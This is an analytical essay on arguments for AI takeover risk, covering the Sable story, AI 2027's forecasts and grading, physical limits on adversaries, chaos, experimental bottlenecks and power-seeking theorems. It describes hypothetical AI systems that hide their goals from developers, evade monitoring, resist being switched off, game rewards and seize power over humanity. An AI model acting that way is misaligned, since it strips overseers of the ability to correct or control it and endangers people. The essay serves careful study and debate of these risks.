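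Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed the story down. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the plot almost straight to superintelligence. They thought this could happen but that readers would find it less plausible. They do endorse parts of the story. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the story's ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, and say they included only one AI as capable as Sable partly because that is realistic.

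*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, is a forecast with dates. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen. In their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI systems then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and people survive.

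AI 2027 took more than a year to produce and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems and decide how each would respond to events. Its team also wrote separate forecasts of computing power, of the AI's goals and of how quickly AI would improve. Lifland, in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), said that the figures for computing power went more or less directly into the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each level of ability came later and mostly explained dates already in the story, because moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecasts and the story are therefore not two independent arguments for 2027.

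Kokotajlo and Lifland say in *AI 2027* that the story's timing is roughly their mode, the single most likely date. Their median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, was somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less has 2027 as her mode, but still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event will happen in some other year.

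Lifland said the authors tried to pick what they thought most likely on the important points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, he recalled putting the chance that the AI would develop the particular goals in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the scenario unrealistically uneventful. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none occurs. A writer who followed this rule for three years would leave out all such events, although there is a 67 per cent chance of at least one. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few extraordinary events.

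Sable's story has no schedule, so it can't be faulted for a missed date as *AI 2027* can. It could lose its value as an example if a step it needs turned out to be impossible, and its ending would become less credible if people learned how to give AI systems the goals they intended.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It scored each numerical prediction by pace, with 100 per cent meaning progress exactly on schedule. Overall, it put progress at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the project preferred to average across categories.

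| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The story's writers expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

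Some of the grades depend on which forecast the authors count as their prediction. For example, one measure is the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Progress on this measure was slightly faster than in a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 66 per cent as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also well behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. A controlled trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that AI tools of that period slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project commented that the lower starting point arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since the speed-up had grown substantially during the year. In a later exchange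 on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the forecasters said that since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast and the leading company's valuation had roughly caught up to the forecast level.

The predictions about revenue and computing power have done better than those about test scores and research speed. The authors also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule, including its account of AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the numerical predictions because they are easier to satisfy and the authors assessed them themselves. They admit that some passages described things that were already true at publication.

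Kokotajlo had also published a scenario in 2021 about the following five years. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the 2027 story to make it more engaging, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario was right about nearly everything. But American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before the scenario had them, and the rise it predicted in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. In these examples, Kokotajlo underestimated how fast the technology would advance and overestimated how soon it would affect society.

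A good record on chips, revenue and chatbots is some reason to trust *AI 2027* about the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence for the scenario's controversial claims, such as that an AI will deceive its developers and later kill nearly everyone, because the grading covers only 2025.

### What critics say about Sable

Alexander also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Astral Codex Ten. He mainly objects to an invented technique called parallel scaling, which makes Sable much more capable by letting it run on more processors at once. He finds the technique possible but calls it a deus ex machina. He expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over years, whereas in the story the technique makes a single AI suddenly dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, he wants them to argue for it, because that is their real disagreement with people like him.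 If they don't, he suspects they included it to rig the story's outcome.

The rest of Sable's story is a series of dramatic successes, and Alexander thinks each one gives readers another chance to stop believing it. Readers can just as easily imagine each attempt failing. A monitoring system could flag Sable's strange reasoning, someone could trace the money, or a human helper could go to the police. Sable's plans succeed because the story was written that way, so their success is not evidence about a real system. *AI 2027* needs fewer lucky breaks because companies and governments hand control to the AI for their own reasons.

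Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Sable has many options and that the story follows one of them, chosen arbitrarily. If one helper goes to the police, Sable has others. They think ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing, but they didn't have the space. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, recommends the book to readers who doubt this point, which the reviewer never found implausible. The reply is a good answer to the objection that one step might fail, as long as the failure doesn't lead people to shut Sable down.

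One retelling of the story leaves out parallel scaling. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the Sable in its 40-minute video is closer to existing language models. It reasons in words instead of long lists of numbers, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of current technology might be enough. This version suggests that parallel scaling is a replaceable detail, though it assumes that thousands of separate copies would all stay loyal to the same plan.

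Collier makes a more general objection in *More Was Possible*. She thinks the book's argument depends on AI going rapidly from below human ability to far above it, an assumption the book barely defends. The book says humanity will get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely, which she thinks follows only if existing systems are so different from the dangerous ones that researchers can't learn from them. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there.

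Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden jump in ability, and one of the alternative openings on the book's website doesn't contain one. In it, AI improves gradually, businesses use it more and more, and developers patch each problem as it appears. Then, on an otherwise ordinary day, AI systems become strong enough to push humanity aside if they act together.

Collier's objection still applies to the gradual version, which assumes that the patches that worked before that Tuesday would fail after it. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect this. There are many levels of power between a helpless system and one that can conquer the world. Microsoft, their example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through similar levels, where people could notice problems and correct them, as developers have done with each generation of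 language models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system that expects to win later has reason to behave well until then. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, defended the review by arguing that to justify its title, the book needs to show that current safety techniques will certainly fail, not just that they might.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is worth doing, and the *AI 2027* team tried it. Lifland said the team struggled to write a realistic good ending in which humanity had more than a few extra months to solve the problem. In the good ending they published, people survive partly through luck.

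Asking for a story in which humanity survives is not entirely fair. Humanity may survive because one of many possible things went wrong with the AI's plan, and that kind of outcome makes a poor story even when it is likely. The many paths to extinction also share two conditions: the AI's goals conflict with human survival, and people are too weak to stop it. If a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that both conditions will hold, the combined probability of all these paths can't exceed 30 per cent, however many there are.

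### Which objections reach the conclusion

A reader can test an objection to a scenario by changing the disputed step and asking whether the ending would still follow. Sable's story would end the same way if Galvanic had another name, if the pandemic were a financial crisis, or if Sable became more capable without parallel scaling. An objection to one of these details therefore weakens the conclusion only if the alternatives would fail too.

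| Objection | What it refutes if it is correct |
|---|---|
| A particular event in the story is unlikely | Nothing, unless the ending needs that event |
| A step the ending doesn't need is physically impossible | This version of the story |
| The predicted year passes without the event | The timetable |
| People can reliably correct AI systems as they grow more capable | Every version in which the AI acts against people |
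| Other AI systems would detect and stop a hostile one | Every version in which the hostile AI faces real resistance |

The last two objections are as hard to establish as an upper bound on capability, but evidence can partly support them. If several stories depend on the same condition, and good results from safety research halve a reader's estimate of its probability from 50 to 25 per cent, her estimate for each of those stories also halves, as long as her other estimates stay the same.

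Supporters who say that many paths lead to catastrophe should also describe several and state which conditions they share. If *AI 2027* and Sable's story both depend on an AI that hides its goals from its developers, they aren't two independent reasons to expect a catastrophe, even though their companies, dates and weapons differ.

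## What can be ruled out for any adversary, however capable?

An upper bound on capability must cover every strategy an adversary could use. Very few arguments do this, and those few rest on a law of physics, a mathematical proof or a complete search of a small setting.

Physics limits how fast any computer can run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to switch between two distinct states, and this time gets shorter as the system's energy increases. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

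2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules to work with. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated its top speed as 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. HPCwire (2000) reported that this limit would hold whatever technology engineers invented.

A proof can show that there is a limit to how much an adversary can learn. Suppose someone picks the code for a safe at random from 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, and an adversary gets truthful answers to ten yes-or-no questions about it. Ten answers can form only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns. The adversary can try only one code first for each pattern, so its chance of opening the safe on the first try is at most 2¹⁰/2²⁰, or one in 1,024. Greater intelligence can't improve those odds. Cryptographers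 use related proofs to show that some messages are unreadable without the key.

Complete search works for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. Programmers have worked backwards from the possible endings to find the result of every such position, and stored the results in tables. A player who starts from a drawn position and consults the tables can't lose to any opponent, just as a careful adult can't lose at tic-tac-toe. Nobody has done this for the full game, which has far too many positions.

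Each of these bounds holds only while its assumptions are true. The adversary could easily open the safe if the owner had written the code on a note, and the chess player could lose if someone had tampered with the tables.

### How high the physical limits are

Yudkowsky accepts in his 2022 list at MIRI that there are theoretical limits on how much a mind can learn from evidence, but says they "seem very high". His example is that one bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over a set of hypotheses. Strictly, this limit holds only on average. An adversary that asks whether a safe's code is 407,112 and hears "yes" has eliminated every other code, but it will almost always hear "no".

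Even at one bit per answer, 33 well-chosen answers are enough to pick out one person from the world's eight billion. A photograph can contain millions of bits, though many are redundant or irrelevant to any particular question. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle for an adversary cut off from almost all information, but probably not for one that can read the internet.

Lloyd's limit is also very high. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* compared it with the best chips of the time, which performed about 10¹³ operations per second. Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴ for each copy of a human-level AI, so by his figure a kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit could run about 5 × 10³⁶ copies. Nobody could build such a computer in practice. Running it would release as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb and destroy it. The limits on computers engineers could build must be lower, but physicists have not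 shown that they are low enough to protect anyone.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for a tighter limit on what a superintelligence could do. They chose to study prediction because they expected a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage there. Their main evidence comes from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. For example, weather simulations are useful for forecasting several days ahead, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

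Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the effect for an idealised table where a ball bounces between three discs without friction. Suppose the ball is a small distance d to one side of its predicted path when it hits a disc of radius R. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least d/R from the expected angle, and the bounce doubles this difference. After travelling a distance L to the next disc, the ball is off course by at least

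(2L / R) × d.

Heninger uses discs with a radius of 2 centimetres, placed 5 centimetres apart, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Once the error exceeds 2 centimetres, the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (the width of an atom) | 12 |
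| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This seems too strict for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle would allow errors as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. His main point still holds, because measuring the starting position ten million times more precisely gains only ten bounces. The vibration of atoms in the ball and discs would probably spoil the prediction well before the 22nd bounce.

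Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month may still know how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even such statistics change unpredictably.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time. The paper leaves the question open because neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. It describes a kind of scenario that this unpredictability would undermine, in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice when you talk to the next person, and this sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. Chaos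 is a good objection to that plan but a much weaker one to ordinary fraud, because a fraudster who writes to 10,000 people doesn't need to know which of them will reply.

A limit on prediction also doesn't show that people are close to it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint, discusses a forecasting tournament on political and economic events. The best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and many had no special knowledge of the subjects. The preprint concludes that prediction has real limits, but that they don't provide much of a meaningful upper bound on AI. The tournament supports this conclusion for events within a year, but for long-range political forecasts, the preprint also cites research in which experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

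### Steering what nobody can predict

Professional pinball players score well even though nobody can predict the game. Heninger explains that they avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming for ramps that score points and return it safely. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A critic commenting on LessWrong's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* drew the opposite conclusion, because Heninger had calculated a limit on prediction but had not shown any limit on the score. Another reader quoted a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

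Frequent correction can replace long-range prediction. Suppose a device could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 millimetres of its intended path after every bounce. The next bounce would increase the error to about half a millimetre, and the device would correct it again. The device could keep the ball close to its path for a thousand bounces without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

The critic argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. In experimental fusion reactors, fast but fairly simple control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor vibrates its pivot quickly enough.

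Engineers can also build structures in which the unpredictable details don't matter. Nobody can calculate the path of each swirl in a water pipe, but the walls keep the water inside and the pressure pushes it to the tap. Discover's *The Physics of . . . Waterslides* reports that designers can't know exactly how the water on a slide will behave, yet they rely on it to carry riders safely to the pool.

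*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the world's unpredictability made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has. But this argument only rebuts a claimed upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. It doesn't show that any particular system can be controlled, and nobody has yet steered a hurricane, as the paper suggests doing.

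Steering also requires some means of affecting the system. A pinball player with no flippers can only watch, and an AI that can't send messages or operate machines has no way to correct a plan that is going wrong. Chaos makes isolation more effective, because an isolated AI would have to get everything right in advance.

### Does new technology need slow experiments?

An adversary that wants to build a new kind of machine may need facts that nobody has discovered yet. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, argues that a superintelligence would have to discover them by trial and error, relying largely on human labour. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but its engineers were building on decades of earlier work. The post argues that new nanotechnology is better compared with inventions that had little earlier research behind them, such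 as the first aeroplane, which took the Wright brothers four years. The first vaccine based on messenger RNA reached mass production 36 years after researchers first synthesised the molecule.

Factories add further delays. *Contra EY* quotes an engineer's comment that no factory is fully autonomous, and that a computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to make even with the right machinery. If a design needed five successive versions of a chip, manufacturing alone would take 70 to 120 weeks. The post predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

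These histories don't show how much of the time went on experiments. Researchers also spent years thinking, looking for money or working on something else. If experiments take up a fraction w of a project that lasts T years, a mind that did all its thinking instantly would still need w × T years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only one k-th as many successive rounds, the project would take

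w × T / k

years. The table applies this to a 30-year project.

| Share of the time spent on experiments | Same number of rounds | One tenth as many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 3 years | About 4 months |

The two sides disagree mainly about k. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but says it would still need some. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because other people have already tested every component. There are no such tested parts for nanomachines. The post also doubts that simulation could replace the missing tests. The physical laws are known, but calculating the behaviour of a large object directly from them takes far too much computation,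 so physicists use approximations and check them against experiments.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that good approximations already predict the behaviour of many molecules with a small fraction of the computation a full simulation needs, and that the internet contains plenty of measurements to check them against. Once an AI understood a few basic parts, it could design larger machines from them without simulating every atom again. Another thought that people depend on experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes. A more reliable mind could combine many weak clues and add safety margins or backup plans for whatever it didn't know.

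Running many experiments at once would help too, but only if the AI could plan them in advance. If the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, the AI has to run them in sequence, however many laboratories it has.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy Lee replies that they write in their own book that nobody, however clever, can predict the specific results of evolution. He thinks the problem is more than a shortage of data, because he suspects that living things, battles and elections are too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Even a superintelligence would then have to try things and see what happened.

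The two claims in the book are compatible, because designing one organism that works is easier than predicting which organisms evolution will produce. But Lee's objection still counts against the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A designer can choose the parts of a new organism but not the environment it has to survive in, and people don't yet know enough about living cells to say how many tests the design would need. Some experiments are probably unavoidable for machines made of unfamiliar parts, but thirty years and a week are both guesses about the time needed.

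Even a firm answer would apply only to new physical technology. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* says that an AI could take control of human institutions without nanobots, by turning people against one another. It would still need some of those people to keep its computers running.

### What else limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed these obstacles in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposed asking, similarly, how much extra intelligence helps with a task and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

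*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

- the time that experiments take
- the need for data that doesn't exist yet
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems
- constraints that come from humans
- the laws of physics

Only the last is absolute. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around the others gradually, without removing them completely.

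He still predicts, in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. If AI sped up other technology as much, the 30 years in *Contra EY* would become three. So someone can take all of these bottlenecks seriously and still expect change that most institutions would struggle to keep up with.

AI's record in science since 2024 fits the list fairly well. Progress has been especially fast in mathematics, where a system can work without a laboratory and often check its own answers. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have done better. Progress in medicine has been slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung-disease drug and design the molecule, which took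 about 18 months, but more than four years then passed before it published the results of a trial with 71 patients. However, part of that delay exists to protect patients, and a hostile system would have no reason to accept it.

Critics of the essay thought Amodei gave the bottlenecks too much weight. A commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* didn't see how anyone could be confident that they couldn't be sped up or avoided. On a mirror of the same page, a reader argued that experiments could go at least ten times faster with humanlike robots than with people. This may be true eventually, but someone has to build the robots first, and existing factories limit how fast that can happen.

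### Which limits could decide a conflict

A commenter on Heninger's pinball article observed that an AI only has to beat humans, not physics. Humans are subject to the same physical laws, so a limit far above both sides' capabilities gives neither an advantage. Lloyd's limit and the speed of light are both examples. At light speed, a signal can reach the opposite side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, faster than a person can react.

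Mathematical limits can rule out a particular method of attack. No adversary can reliably guess a randomly chosen code that protects a weapon, but one might bribe the person who knows it. Similarly, chaos rules out plans that depend on a long, exact sequence of predictions, but an adversary that can watch events and respond to them has other options. To conclude from either limit that the adversary will fail, the defenders would have to show that every other method is ruled out too.

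Having to run experiments mainly delays an adversary, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone discovers a secret project and stops it. A three-month project would have a 14 per cent chance of being stopped, and a three-year project an 84 per cent chance. If the monthly chance were only 0.5 per cent, the three-year project would have about a 17 per cent chance of being stopped. Slow experiments give little protection if nobody is looking for them, or if people are willingly running them for the AI.

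While an AI depends on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, that dependence could decide the outcome of a conflict. But it wouldn't protect people from an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or from one that kept some of them under its control. No law of nature makes the dependence permanent. It would end once machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories without human help, and companies may build such machines for ordinary commercial reasons.

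## What must be known about an adversary's goals?

A chess spectator knows what both players want. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he understands Kasparov's goals, but he limits this to "the confines of the chess board". Nobody knows the goals of a future AI system, so the chess comparison can't show by itself that humanity would lose to one.

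Knowing how skilled an adversary is doesn't make up for not knowing its goals. Suppose a grandmaster plays a child, and a spectator thinks he is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose to cheer the child up. He can do either almost without fail, so she should give him about a 50 per cent chance of winning. Learning that he is even stronger than she thought shouldn't change her estimate, because the extra skill also makes him better at losing.

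To predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that achieving its goals would bring it into conflict with people. The rules of chess guarantee conflict, since one player's win is the other's loss, but outside chess the forecaster has to argue for it.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, survival and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis,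 a conjecture in mathematics.

If the thesis is true, a forecaster can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal, much as an investor can predict that a company will seek money without knowing what it makes.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of instrumental convergence. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

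To illustrate the result, suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The right door leads to a hall, and from there the robot can go to a library or a workshop and stay as long as it likes. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited time, so the moments it spends in the corridor and the hall don't count. Suppose being off, staying in the library and staying in the workshop are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the robot, in some order.

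| Off | Library | Workshop | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The robot should avoid the switch in four of the six cases, although none of the reward functions includes a term for survival. If the right door led to n places to stay, and the robot valued all the final states differently, being off would be best in only one case out of n + 1, or one in a thousand if there were 999 places.

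Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions. The first factor keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the hall is 2/3, the average of the larger of two. If the hall led to nine places, its power would be 9/10.

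The theorem covers any agent that maximises its average reward and faces a choice between two separate groups of long-run outcomes. If the larger group contains a copy of the smaller one, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger group as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

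The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that behaves optimally and can see which state it is in. It also requires the agent to care about the future. A robot that valued only the next moment would be equally likely to prefer the switch or the hall.

The theorem also uses "most" in a technical sense, giving every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose among rearrangements at random. If they reliably trained the robot to value being off above everything else, it would go left every time, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

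Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. The same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because doing so would leave the robot with fewer options. The researchers conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say nobody yet formally understands when this would happen. They also give an example of an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

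*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the result to many decision procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. These include any procedure that depends only on the outcomes' expected utility. This makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which are rarely optimal, but it still only counts possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will end up with.

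### Is a tendency enough?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people often treat three claims as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that such agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He thinks that an argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but that its supporters have mostly defended the first.

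Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Similarly, an AI that would benefit from more power might also care about things it would have to sacrifice to get it. Those who predict that it would seize power would have to show that it would care so little about people that it would be willing to disempower them completely.

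The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a related criticism, which he calls instrumental divergence. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, an agent with random desires would only be biased towards certain choices, not guaranteed to make them. The robot in the corridor has such a bias, since four of the six orderings send it right and two send it left. Gallow still finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later.

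*The Veto Variable* replies that there's no need to assume that goals are drawn at random. It argues from premises about persistence that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is. But the paper concedes that we can't predict what an AI will do if we know the direction of an incentive but not its size. For example, a robot might have some reason to avoid being switched off and a much stronger reason to obey its owner.

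A bias can still be large enough to matter. If the robot has 999 other places to go and its values are spread evenly over them, its bias against the switch is close to a guarantee. Whether real training spreads an AI's values at all like this is a factual question that we can't answer from Gallow's argument or the theorem.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. His reason is that it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a large fortune gives more power than a seat in parliament to someone who wants to build a telescope, but perhaps not to someone who wants to change the law. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute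 power. This seems right, because someone who controlled everything could both build the telescope and change the law.

If Tarsney is right, an AI's ability affects its likely behaviour. An AI that could never take over might have no clear reason to prefer one kind of influence to another, while one that could easily take over would have an option that serves nearly any goal. A strong lower bound on an AI's capability is therefore some evidence about what it would try, but its values could still rule out a takeover.

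Thorstad also considers whether training is likely to produce AI systems with goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that training can go wrong. An agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad expects a model that understands human morality to interpret its instructions more sensibly. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons.

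That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem. But a system can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it, so the answer is weaker evidence about how an AI would act during a long task, when breaking a rule might be the only way to succeed.

### What would count as winning?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected to the chess comparison in 2024 in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy. He asked why anyone should picture a zero-sum game with all humans as one player and all AI systems as the other. He also asked what it would mean for the AI to win, since it might kill everyone or merely end up with more resources than people have.

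An AI could win in ways that have very different results for the losing side. If it ran profitable businesses, paid its taxes and came to own most of the economy, it could get much of what it wanted without breaking a law. People might be richer than before, or they might gradually lose their influence over governments and companies. A forecaster who predicts that "AI will win" should therefore specify which outcome she means.

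A simple calculation shows when an AI would prefer trade to conflict. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and would get nothing if it lost. It has a chance p of winning a conflict that would destroy a share c of all resources, and a deal would give it a share t without a fight. It does better by fighting only if

p × (1 − c) > t.

If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the conflict would destroy 30 per cent of all resources, fighting would get it 42 per cent of the original resources on average, so it would do better to accept a deal for half. If it has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the conflict would destroy only 5 per cent, fighting would get it 94 per cent on average, and people would have to offer it nearly everything to make a deal more attractive.

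An AI with a modest goal would choose differently. If it had no use for more than 1 per cent of the world's resources, a deal that reliably gave it this share would satisfy it completely, while a 99 per cent chance of victory would still leave some risk of failure. But it would have to trust people to keep the deal and not switch it off later.

Barnett's objection shows that the chess comparison leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know about the AI's aims, but it doesn't show that conflict is unlikely. When neither side is sure of winning, both have reason to bargain. But if the AI could win easily and lose little by fighting, people would have to rely on it having modest goals or caring about people.

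### How people turn "could" into a probability

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed their book, considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and suggests 1 to 40 per cent. In his comment on MIRI's strategy, Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent. He understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 per cent unless the world paused development.

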